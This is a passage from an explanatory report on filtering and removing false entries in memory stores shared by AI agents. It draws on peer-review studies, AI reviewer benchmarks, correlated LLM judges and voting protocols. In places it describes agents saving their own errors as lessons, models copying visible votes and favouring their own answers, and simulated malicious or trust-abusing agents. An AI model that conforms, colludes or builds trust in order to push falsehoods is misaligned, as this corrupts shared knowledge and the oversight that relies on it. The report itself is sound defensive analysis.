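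Independent confirmation can still be useful. The calculation with three supports relied on sources backing true claims more often than false ones, and separate observers presumably do agree on a truth more often than on the same mistake. The researchers removed that advantage by design when they wrote equal numbers of true and false claims with independent confirmation. Their experiment therefore shows that independence can't settle a particular case, but not how much it helps on average. That depends on how often sources make the same mistake, which a reviewer will seldom know.

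### Two committees and one paper

Scientists have relied on admission review for much longer, and have tested it by giving the same paper to two groups of reviewers and by planting errors in manuscripts.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has run the two-group test twice. Cortes and Lawrence ran one of these tests as the conference's chairs in 2014, sending about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, and they revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

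Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. The 23% counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, and without them it would be 27%. Again, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed less when they had to be more selective. They recommended 29 and 25 papers for the most prominent slots, and only three papers were on both lists.

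To find the cause, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as a sum,

*score* = *quality* + *generosity* + *opinion*,

where quality is what all reviewers of a paper see in it, generosity is a reviewer's habit of marking high or low, and opinion is that reviewer's own view of that paper. After they corrected for generosity, quality and opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores. Among the accepted papers, the scores had no correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, they did. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones, which is some comfort if the filter's job is only to keep rubbish out.

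They also warn against treating agreement as a sign of quality, since two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. The comparison with agents' traces is loose. Conference reviewers judge how novel and important a paper is, which leaves much more room for reasonable disagreement than whether a library has agreed to host an event.

### What reviewers miss

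Tests with planted errors are closer to the task of an agent's reviewer because there is something definite to find. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) planted errors in a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Only some of the reviewers knew who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on about two of the paper's weaknesses on average, and neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring a signature made a significant difference. But reviewers who didn't know who the authors were were less likely to recommend rejection. So removing names from traces may change what a reviewer decides without helping it find more errors.

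A larger trial by Schroter and colleagues in 2008 used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the researchers approached more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly three in ten. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* adds that the altered papers were reports of clinical trials, with the original authors' names removed. The reviewers were the journal's own, so the low score is hard to attribute to a poor choice of reviewers.

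Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials, with 616 reviewers, that compared workshops, self-teaching packages, mentoring or feedback with the journal's usual procedure. These interventions did not measurably improve review quality, but results varied a good deal between trials, and a modest effect is still possible.

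AI reviewers now find a larger share of planted errors, at least in some tests. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most informative recent study because it also measured false alarms. The team planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or the general argument. The best of twelve systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. On clean copies of the same papers, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

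The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Claude's score to 53% and Gemini's to 37%, but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

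The results on citations are the most relevant to a shared store, because checking a citation means testing a claim against its source. In astrophysics, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which always retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models already knew the literature. A reviewer of notes about things like the library booking can't rely on its training, so it is at best in the same position as the models that reviewed astrophysics papers. A designer should force it to open the sources and still expect it to miss many mismatches.

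Some errors are omissions, which reviewers can miss because there is no wrong text to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions, such as a missing statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. A note that leaves out "subject to confirmation" contains the same kind of error. A reviewer would be more likely to notice it with a list of what that type of claim should contain.

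Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the number of comments suggests they could be a problem. One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors while making 704 comments on the ten papers. Many of the other comments may have been fair, since the original papers had faults, but nobody checked. If a reviewer made 70 objections to each trace, a filter that rejected every trace with an objection would admit almost nothing.

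Detection rates also vary a lot between tests. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion, in which the best system found 27% of the errors. That system used a much smaller model than the best systems in the other two tests, and it sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the review. The BMJ reviewers' three in ten and the 71 or 81% don't show whether people or machines are better at finding errors, because they reviewed different papers with different errors.

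### Lessons that two agents must approve

Agents also store lessons about how to do a task, often from their own experience. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong. Suppose an airline's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries it, and the system refuses. On reflection, the agent decides it took the steps in the wrong order, and it stores advice to reorder them and try again. The paper calls this the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent endorses its own error and saves it as guidance.

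The proposed remedy is a procedure called Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV). Two agents running on different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. An agent on a third model compares the four attempts and proposes one to three lessons. The original two agents then review each lesson separately, using all four attempts, the task's rules and any tool responses. They are instructed to reject by default, and a lesson enters the memory only if both approve it.

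Human annotators judged which of the lessons proposed from a set of retail tasks were correct, as a way to measure the review step. Without review, 80% of the lessons were correct, which happens to match the share of true traces in the invented store (800 true and 200 false). The results below are scaled to that store.

| Who must approve | Good lessons admitted (of 800) | Bad lessons admitted (of 200) | Precision |
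|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| Reviewer A alone | 720 | 80 | 90.0% |
| Reviewer B alone | 704 | 64 | 91.7% |
| Both | 656 | 24 | 96.5% |

This pair rejected most of the bad lessons that either reviewer alone would have accepted. Reviewer A let through 40% of the bad lessons and reviewer B 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would have let through about 13%, and the actual figure was 12%. The pair also rejected 144 good lessons in 800, or 18%. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many lessons the annotators judged, so we can't tell how much of this is luck.

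Bad lessons affected later behaviour. The researchers picked cases in which an agent's search had returned a lesson that annotators confirmed was a trap, and ran them 60 times in each of three conditions. With the bad lesson in place, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. When the researchers removed the lesson, it repeated the error in 30% and completed the task in 55%. When they corrected the lesson, it repeated the error in 20% and completed the task in 65%. A reviewer that can correct a lesson may therefore do more good than one that can only reject it.

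Across all the retail tasks, the gain from review was smaller. Agents succeeded 82.2% of the time with no stored lessons, 87.1% with EDV's unreviewed lessons and 88.6% with its reviewed lessons. Most of the improvement came from comparing several attempts. Review added only about 6% to the tokens needed to build the memory. When Zhu and colleagues added the same double approval to a rival method, success rose only from 86.0% to 86.4%.

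EDV's reviewers had much better evidence than the filters in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. The reviewers could see what happened when an agent followed a piece of advice, and could compare it with written rules that no agent in the group had produced. The filters were given a claim and cited documents that often contained the falsehood. This difference in evidence probably explains much of the difference in results, and it suggests that designers should give a reviewer at least one piece of evidence that doesn't pass through the writer.

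EDV has so far only been used offline. A single agent uses the memory, which stays fixed once it is complete, so nobody has tested EDV on a store that many agents write to all day. The reviewers also assess lessons from their own attempts and may share the misconception behind them. Zhu and colleagues' review prompt lists lessons from earlier tasks in the same field as the official rules, so an approved bad lesson may help to get the next one approved.

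## Turning several reviewers' judgements into one decision

Zhu and colleagues admitted a lesson only if both reviewers approved it. A group of five reviewers could require three, four or five approvals, and could give some reviewers' votes more weight than others'. The best rule depends mostly on how convincing the false traces are and how often the reviewers make the same mistake.

### What a majority adds

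The usual case for adding reviewers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter does better than chance and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching certainty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the theorem to panels of language models.

In the invented store of 800 true and 200 false traces, a single reviewer was right 70% of the time. With five such reviewers, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are. There are ways to pick three correct reviewers out of five in ten combinations, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the probability is

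10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The majority is right 83.7% of the time, so it admits about 33 false traces and rejects about 130 true ones, while the single reviewer admits 60 and rejects 240. Precision rises from 90.3% to 95.4%, and recall also rises. A stricter single reviewer could not have improved both. A majority vote of twenty-five such reviewers would be right about 98% of the time.

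### When most reviewers accept the falsehood

Reviewers who are right 70% of the time overall may still be wrong about a particular kind of trace. The note about the library cites a real email and sounds like something a library would agree to. If each reviewer accepts falsehoods like that with probability 0.6, a majority of five accepts them with probability 0.68 and a majority of 25 with probability 0.85. By Condorcet's reasoning, when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

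Requiring all five to approve cuts the probability to 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. But if each reviewer accepts a true trace with probability 0.9, all five accept it with probability 0.9⁵, or only 0.59. The table shows how several rules perform on the invented store, with all 200 false traces now this convincing.

| Approvals needed | True traces admitted (of 800) | False traces admitted (of 200) | Precision |
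|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 720 | 120 | 85.7% |
| Three of five | 793 | 137 | 85.3% |
| Four of five | 735 | 67 | 91.6% |
| Five of five | 472 | 16 | 96.8% |

A majority of these reviewers is slightly less precise than one of them alone. Its main effect is to let more true traces through.

These reviewers approve most of what they see, so an approval is weak evidence compared with a rejection. An approval multiplies the odds that a trace is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while a rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. In this store, the odds that a trace is true start at 4 to 1. After three approvals and two rejections they are 4 × 1.5³ × 0.25², or about 0.84 to 1, so a trace that passes by three votes to two has only a 46% probability of being true.

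A stricter rule lets a group reject what most of its members would accept, but it also rejects many good traces. Giving reviewers a different task from readers can filter out falsehoods while losing fewer good traces. Someone who reads the library note to find out where to send the chairs will probably take it at face value, but a reviewer can be told to open the email and find the sentence in which the library agrees. If that lowered the chance of accepting a falsehood from 0.6 to 0.3 and left the chance for true traces at 0.9, a plain majority of five would admit 16% of the false traces and 99% of the true ones.

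A vote can also go wrong when reviewers have different information. If only one of five reviewers has seen the library's second email, which says the hall is closed, the other four will outvote that reviewer even though its evidence settles the matter. A group should therefore collect reasons along with votes, and let a documented objection stop the count until someone has looked into it.

### Setting the bar by cost

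How strict the rule should be depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *q* be the probability that a trace is true, given everything the reviewers know. Let *V* be the value of admitting it if it is true and *H* the harm of admitting it if it is false. Admitting the trace gains *qV* on average and costs (1 − *q*)*H*, while rejecting it gains and costs nothing. So the group should admit it if *qV* is larger than (1 − *q*)*H*, which rearranges to

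*q* > *H* / (*H* + *V*).

If a false trace does four times as much harm as a true one does good, *q* must be at least 80% to accept a trace. For the reviewers in the table, *q* is 96.8% after five approvals, 83.5% after exactly four and 46% after exactly three, so the group should require at least four. If the harm is ten times the good, the minimum rises to 91% and the group should require all five. Above about thirty times, even five approvals aren't enough, and the group needs better evidence or better reviewers.

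In this calculation, the best threshold for admitting a trace need not be a majority. The original reviewers are right 70% of the time about both true and false traces. If only two of five approve a trace, it still has a 63% chance of being true, because most proposals in this store are true. A group should therefore admit it if admitting a false trace does as much harm as admitting a true one does good.

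*H* and *V* vary a lot between traces. A note that every agent loads automatically can do far more harm than one that few will open. A true claim that other agents will soon repeat loses little by rejection, but a warning that nobody else is going to give may lose a great deal. If acting on a false warning wastes ten minutes and ignoring a true one wastes ninety, the bar is only 10%, and the group should admit a warning that it thinks is probably mistaken. (It can label the warning as unconfirmed.)

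The group can also ask for evidence. If asking a question involves a loss of *c* and always settles the matter, it is better than admitting the trace when *c* is less than (1 − *q*)*H* and better than rejecting it when *c* is less than *qV*. A message to the library is much less trouble than sending a van of chairs to the wrong address, so a group with a split vote should nearly always send the message. Few real questions settle a matter completely, and nobody will know *H* and *V* exactly, but a rough ratio of the two is still a better guide than a fixed count of three.

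### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

All the calculations so far treated the reviewers' mistakes as independent. If reviewers share a model, a source or a way of reasoning, they are more likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

The usual measure of this is the effective number of reviewers. If one vote has variance *s*², the average of *n* independent votes has variance *s*²/*n*. When each pair of votes has correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. The effective number is the number of independent reviewers whose average would vary just as much:

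effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The effective number of independent reviewers in a group of *n* is *n* when the correlation between their judgements, *r*, is 0, and 1 when *r* is 1. Adding reviewers never raises it above 1/*r*. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent voters.

In the running example, suppose that all five reviewers in effect share one judgement on 40% of traces and judge independently on the other 60%. Each is still right 70% of the time. The correlation between their errors is then 0.4, and the effective number of reviewers is 1.9. The majority is right 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 83.7% of the time, or 78%, so it admits about 44 false traces instead of 33 and rejects about 174 true ones instead of 130.

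More reviewers would help only with the traces that they judge independently. On the traces where they share a judgement, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be wrong 30% of the time, which is 12% of all traces. *Odds Law* proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases where a common influence makes the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right.

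Correlation also weakens the stricter rules. When each reviewer accepts a convincing falsehood with probability 0.6, unanimity lets through 8% of such falsehoods if the reviewers are independent and 29% if they share 40% of their judgements. Unanimity is meant to catch traces that most reviewers would accept, but this requires at least one reviewer to reject them, and correlated reviewers are more likely to all accept the same falsehood.

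The effective number is not enough to predict how accurate a vote will be. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a vote's accuracy from only the effective number and the accuracy of one voter. For this example, the approximation gives about 73%, but the exact answer is 78%. Two panels with the same correlation can differ in accuracy because their members' errors coincide in different patterns.

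### How independent language models are

Kohli measured the effective number for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A reviewer does something close to this when it checks a note against its source. A model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and *r* was the correlation between two models' errors across 1,000 items, averaged over pairs of models.

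That correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about as much as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual habits would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but identifying the best model requires known answers.

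Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

Some of this correlation comes from the choice of questions. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong came from the most disputed third. A model that sides with a large human minority isn't obviously wrong. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 2.0 on a different task with definite answers.

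Choosing models from different companies did little to fix this. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Newer models seem to be more accurate but no more independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better response in each of the same 400 pairs. The ten judges in the top row are five small open-weight models (which anyone can download), each with two prompts.

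| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small judges | 0.18 | 3.8 | 63% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93% |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 92% |

The three frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones, but their majority was right far more often than that of the ten small judges. The ten could tie, and Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong, which lowers their score. So a designer who picks reviewers for independence alone may end up with inaccurate ones. On a second dataset, where the frontier models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best, with 71% against 68% for the three frontier judges.

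The
 average correlation between judges can fall even as their decisions become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that a group of judges with a shared bias would back the wrong response on up to a fifth of the response pairs. The correlation among all the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the apparent effective number of judges from 3.4 to 6.0, while decisions with at least 75% support became less reliable. The biased judges made the same errors but now disagreed more with the other judges, so averaging over all pairs of judges hid the shared bias.

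Shared errors can greatly reduce a group's accuracy even when one member has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues' two reviewers were much closer to independent, perhaps because each had itself attempted the task. If so, giving reviewers different evidence would make them more independent than using models from different companies, but none of these studies tested that directly.

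### Concealed voting

Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they have seen each other's votes. If two of five reviewers copy whoever votes first, that reviewer controls three votes and decides every case, so the majority's accuracy falls from 83.7% to the 70% of a single reviewer. Longer chains of imitation fall under groupthink. Concealed voting prevents copying by hiding every vote until all the reviewers have voted.

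The program that runs the vote can hold back the results until every reviewer has voted. If the reviewers don't trust whoever runs it, they can use a commit-reveal scheme. Each reviewer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its vote, which reveals nothing about the vote. Once all the fingerprints are in, the reviewers publish their votes, and anyone can check that each vote matches its fingerprint.

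Language models respond to votes they can see. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), four models answered difficult science questions and then voted on the answers. When they could see the running count, the group chose the answer that got the first vote 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when they couldn't. Some models wrote in their logs that they were following the majority.

Showing the models who had written each answer made them vote for their own more often, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions. This suggests hiding authors' names from a panel whose members also write traces, at least until the vote is over. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that four of six models tended to conform more when their votes were public.

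Hiding reviewers' answers from one another can't prevent mistakes that each would make alone. Kohli's nine judges never saw each other's answers, yet they were worth only about two independent judges.

### Weighting reviewers by their record

If some reviewers are better than others, counting their votes equally wastes information. A vote from an independent reviewer who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that the reviewer's verdict is correct by 9, and a vote from one who is right 70% of the time multiplies them by 2.33. The better reviewer should therefore outvote two of the weaker reviewers, who together multiply the odds by 5.4, but should lose to three, who multiply them by 12.7.

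To set these weights, a designer needs to know how often each reviewer is right. Most shared stores have no list of correct answers, so the designer has to estimate reliability indirectly. The easiest measure is how often each reviewer agrees with the group's decisions.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) builds a reputation score on that basis. Each agent has two counts, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1, and its score is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Roughly, *a* goes up when the group accepts the agent's contribution or decides the way the agent voted, and *b* goes up when the group does the opposite. An agent that agreed with eight of ten decisions would score 9/12, or 0.75. Both counts shrink while an agent is inactive. Its score stays the same but rests on less evidence, so new results change it faster.

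The final voting weight mixes this score with a measure of how much other agents trust the reviewer. That part uses EigenTrust, a method from file-sharing networks in which trust from a trusted agent counts for more, starting from a few agents that an administrator has endorsed. Every weight has an upper and a lower limit, and newcomers get the lower one. (An attacker with thousands of false identities could still add up a lot of small weights.)

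Any such score is flawed because it rewards agreement. If four reviewers accept the false note about the library and the fifth rejects it, the fifth loses reputation despite being right. Johnson acknowledges that the argument for the system is circular, because it concludes that honest agents will gain voting weight by assuming that they already hold most of it. A later retraction can correct the scores of reviewers who approved a bad trace, but only if somebody finds the error.

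### A complete protocol

Johnson's proposed procedure for knowledge bases maintained by agents includes both concealed votes and reputation weights. A trace starts as "proposed", may move to "under review", and then becomes either "active" or "retracted". Agents can dispute an active trace, and a newer version can supersede it. A separate program makes every change of state, so no reviewer can admit a trace directly. Each waiting state has a deadline. A writer can resubmit a retracted trace after a delay if there is new evidence or the trace has been substantially revised.

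Most traces should need little attention. The procedure therefore starts with the cheapest decision and escalates only when there is disagreement.

| Stage | When it applies | How the trace gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track | By default | Nobody objects before a deadline of, say, three to six hours |
| Formal vote | After an objection, or on a sensitive topic | The weighted votes reach an acceptance threshold |
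| Arbitration | When the vote falls between acceptance and rejection | An arbiter examines whether the process was fair and decides |

In the formal vote, reviewers may first discuss the trace. They then vote in secret for, against or neither, and choose a reason from a fixed list such as "unsourced" or "redundant". If someone contests the arbiter's decision, the trace goes to a human.

The fast track saves a lot of work, but it admits any trace that nobody objects to, including one that nobody has read. An objection also achieves nothing by itself. If the same five reviewers then decided by simple majority and nobody changed their mind, the convincing falsehood would still get through 68% of the time. To make a difference, the objection has to lead to a stricter rule or bring in evidence that the other reviewers lacked.

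Johnson tested part of this procedure in a simulation with 100 scripted agents. In the moderate scenario, 40% were honest, 15% approved everything, 10% were malicious, and 10% copied the reviewer with the highest reputation. The rest were broken, gamed the rules, or built up trust in order to abuse it. In the stress scenario, 25% were honest and 20% were malicious. Five reviewers judged each of 1,000 traces, of which 50% were good, 30% mediocre and 20% bad. Only good traces counted towards precision. The figures are percentages, averaged over 30 runs.

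| Rule | Precision, moderate | Precision, stress | Recall, moderate | Recall, stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 50.9 | 43.0 | 100 | 100 |
| One reviewer with high reputation | 69.0 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 77.1 |
| Majority vote | 79.1 | 74.0 | 97.1 | 90.3 |
| Full protocol | 82.6 | 80.7 | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| Full protocol without concealed voting | 74.4 | 72.1 | 99.6 | 98.3 |
| Full protocol without reputation weights | 79.4 | 73.8 | 97.1 | 90.6 |

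The full protocol was better than a majority vote in both scenarios, and its lead grew from 3.5 to 6.7 points under stress. But majority voting alone provided most of the improvement over admitting everything. Even with the full protocol, between a sixth and a fifth of the admitted traces fell short of the standard.

Concealed voting contributed the most, at 8.2 points in the moderate scenario and 8.6 under stress. Reputation weights contributed 3.2 and 6.9. The protocol with reputation weights but open voting did worse than a plain majority vote. If some agents copy the most reputable reviewer, open voting gives extra votes to someone who already has extra weight, which would explain the result. The plain majority vote was apparently concealed too, since it scored almost the same as the concealed-vote protocol without reputation weights. A designer with time for only one of these features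 should probably conceal the votes.

No language models took part and the copying was scripted, so the size of the 8-point benefit depends on how many copiers Johnson included and how faithfully they copied. The experiment with visible counts in *Beyond the Strongest LLM* is better evidence that real models imitate, but it measured changes in which answer won, not in how often the group was right.

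Other parts of the protocol have less support. Discussion before the vote made no significant difference. In the moderate scenario, precision was 82.6% with it and 82.5% without it. This is weak evidence about real discussion, because the simulation represented it only as a boost to participants' accuracy. The simulation left out the fast track and arbitration. Johnson also reports that the penalties for misbehaviour never triggered and that removing them changed nothing. Yet the results list between 3 and 7% of honest or broken agents as wrongly penalised under the full protocol, which is hard to reconcile with penalties never triggering.

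Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the programme in which users of X rate explanatory notes on posts. Johnson compared the results with the programme's own verdict on each note, so the test measured agreement with another filter. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched the verdict 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a majority vote, a difference of about three notes. On notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol did worse than a majority vote, at 95.0% against 98.2%. Reputation weights may help when there are only a few reviewers but make decisions worse when there are hundreds.

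### When the majority starts out wrong

A reputation score that rewards agreement is least useful when most of the group already believes a falsehood. For that situation, *Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that instead rewards agents for backing a view before support for it grows.

In their simulation, 100 language-model agents divided support between two scientific theories over 30 rounds. The researchers arbitrarily labelled one theory true. Seventy agents started out believing the false theory and 30 the true one. Ten of those 30 were very hard to sway. In each round, the agents saw a noisy measure of each theory's progress and, under most of the rules, a public signal of its support. The group's decisions determined each theory's resources, which affected its progress.

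An agent's influence was its confidence multiplied by exp(2*c*), where *c* is its credibility. Everyone started with a credibility of 1, and a rise to 1.2 would increase an agent's influence by about half. After each round, credibility changed by

0.1 × (change in the public signal for the agent's theory) × exp(−0.5 × that theory's share of support).

The last factor favours early supporters. An agent whose theory had 20% of the support would earn about 1.4 times as much from the same change as one whose theory had 90%. The public signal rose more when credible agents joined a theory, and a penalty reduced it when support grew quickly among agents with little credibility.

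He and colleagues compared this credibility rule with equal votes, with votes weighted by a stake that grew when the agent's theory made progress, and with agents who saw no social signal. Across ten trials, the credibility rule moved the group steadily towards the true theory. Equal votes and stake-weighted votes moved it further away, because agents saw which theory was popular and joined it. Agents without a social signal improved slowly. The results are curves, so they show the direction of these differences better than their size.

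The group could correct itself because new evidence kept arriving. The true theory had a built-in speed advantage, 1.0 against 0.8, and the agents could see traces of it through the noise. When He and colleagues made the advantage smaller, the group converged more slowly, and when they made the noise extreme, every rule performed badly. The ten stubborn agents also happened to be right. Because the score measures growing support rather than truth, a stubborn minority that was wrong might gain influence in the same way if it could get others to join.

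Rewarding agents for their theory's actual progress worked much worse than rewarding them for its growing support. He and colleagues attribute this to noise and delay in the measure of progress. The credibility rule held up better than stakes or equal votes against the several kinds of attacker they tested. They did not test agents that behave well to earn credibility and then use it to promote a falsehood, or groups that bribe each other to fake momentum.

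For a shared store, a score like this seems best suited to questions that stay open for a long time and attract many agents, such as which of two explanations for a recurring fault is right. It is too slow for the note about the library, because the chairs will have gone to the wrong place long before the agents' credibility has adjusted over thirty rounds.

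## Finding and removing bad traces after publication

Admission review works only while the reviewers keep up. If 42 traces arrive each hour and the reviewers can judge 40, the queue grows by 48 a day. The group then has to publish some traces unreviewed and remove the bad ones afterwards.

### Which traces to publish first

Whether to review traces before publication depends on how much harm bad ones do before somebody removes them. Suppose a share *p* of the traces is bad, agents read each trace *v* times an hour, a bad one stays up for *T* hours, and each reading of it does harm *h*. Publishing without review then causes, on average, *p* × *v* × *T* × *h* of harm per trace.

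In a hypothetical store, agents read each trace twice an hour, and moderators take three hours to remove a false one. A reviewer would stop 70% of the false traces and would need five minutes to judge each trace.

| Share of traces that are false | Time wasted per reading | Average harm per trace | Harm that review prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 8.4 minutes | Review first |
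| 2% | 10 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 0.8 minutes | Publish first |
| 2% | 2 hours | 14.4 minutes | 10.1 minutes | Review first |

The table leaves out the delay that review causes for good traces and the chance that the reviewer wrongly rejects them, both of which favour publishing first. Review before publication is still clearly worthwhile for traces that lead to actions nobody can undo.

Johnson's protocol lets most traces stand unless another agent objects. It sorts traces by topic, with medicine, law and politics as suggested sensitive topics. This sorting would miss the library note, which is on a harmless subject but leads a reader to send out a van full of chairs. Sorting by what readers are likely to do with a trace would probably work better.

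In the worst cases, the protocol lets a reviewer hide a published trace before a full review. Any agent can report illegal content, leaked personal data or an immediate danger. A designated reviewer quickly assesses the report, hides the trace if the report is credible, and leaves the final decision to the full review. An agent loses more reputation for an unfounded report than for an ordinary failed challenge.

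Ordinary challenges are harder to win. Only trusted agents can file one, and a new panel without the original reviewers decides it. Retracting a trace requires a larger panel and a wider margin than accepting it did. These rules make it harder to harass a writer with repeated challenges, but they also protect a trace that was accepted because nobody objected, possibly without anyone having read it. The protocol also limits how often agents can challenge a trace. Once a trace reaches the limit, it stays in its current state until an administrator looks at it, so a few badly argued challenges could leave a falsehood in place for some time.

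### Letting traces fade

Some stores weaken every trace with age unless an agent renews it. The strength of a trace might be its rank in search results or its chance of appearing there. If a trace loses 10% of its strength each hour, the fraction left after *t* hours is 0.9 to the power *t*. Its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or 6.6 hours, and 8% of its strength remains after a day.

Ant trails fade because the scent evaporates. When the food at the end of a trail runs out, returning ants stop adding scent, and the trail disappears without any ant having to judge that it is wrong. Pharaoh's ants also mark branches that lead to nothing with a repellent "no entry" pheromone. The equivalent in a shared store is a note such as "The library has not agreed to host us". The note can stop the next agent from making the same guess, which fading can't do.

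Decay weakens true and false traces alike, so which traces last depends on which ones agents renew. If each renewal adds one unit of strength and a trace loses a tenth of its strength every hour, a trace that agents renew *r* times an hour settles at a strength of about 10*r*. A false booking that agents renew three times an hour would stay at about 30, while a true warning that they need only once a week would fade to almost nothing between uses.

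A designer can improve on this by letting a trace regain strength only when an agent checks it against its source. Repetition alone would then not keep the library note from fading. This approach requires regular checks, so it makes sense to give a weather report a short half-life and a standing safety rule a very long one, or no decay at all.

### Flags, patrols and moderators

Fading is too slow to stop a trace that is doing damage now, so the group has to find it. Readers can flag bad traces, a program can scan new ones, or the group can appoint moderators to look for them.

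Flagging lets readers report errors that a moderator can't see. The one agent that has seen the library's second email can flag the booking, while a moderator who reads only the note has no reason to doubt it. However, an agent won't flag a trace it believes.

A flag can also cover more than one trace. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers who detect a hallucination to flag every memory entry from the same session and alert the agents downstream. This catches related errors that nobody has noticed yet, but it also marks good entries from that session as suspect.

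Wikipedia has the longest record of automatic patrol. ClueBot NG, a program on the English-language site, scores new edits and reverses those that look like vandalism (deliberate damage). Its operators chose a cautious setting that catches about half of all vandalism and leaves the rest to people. Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* records a false-positive rate of 0.25%, or one good edit in 400.

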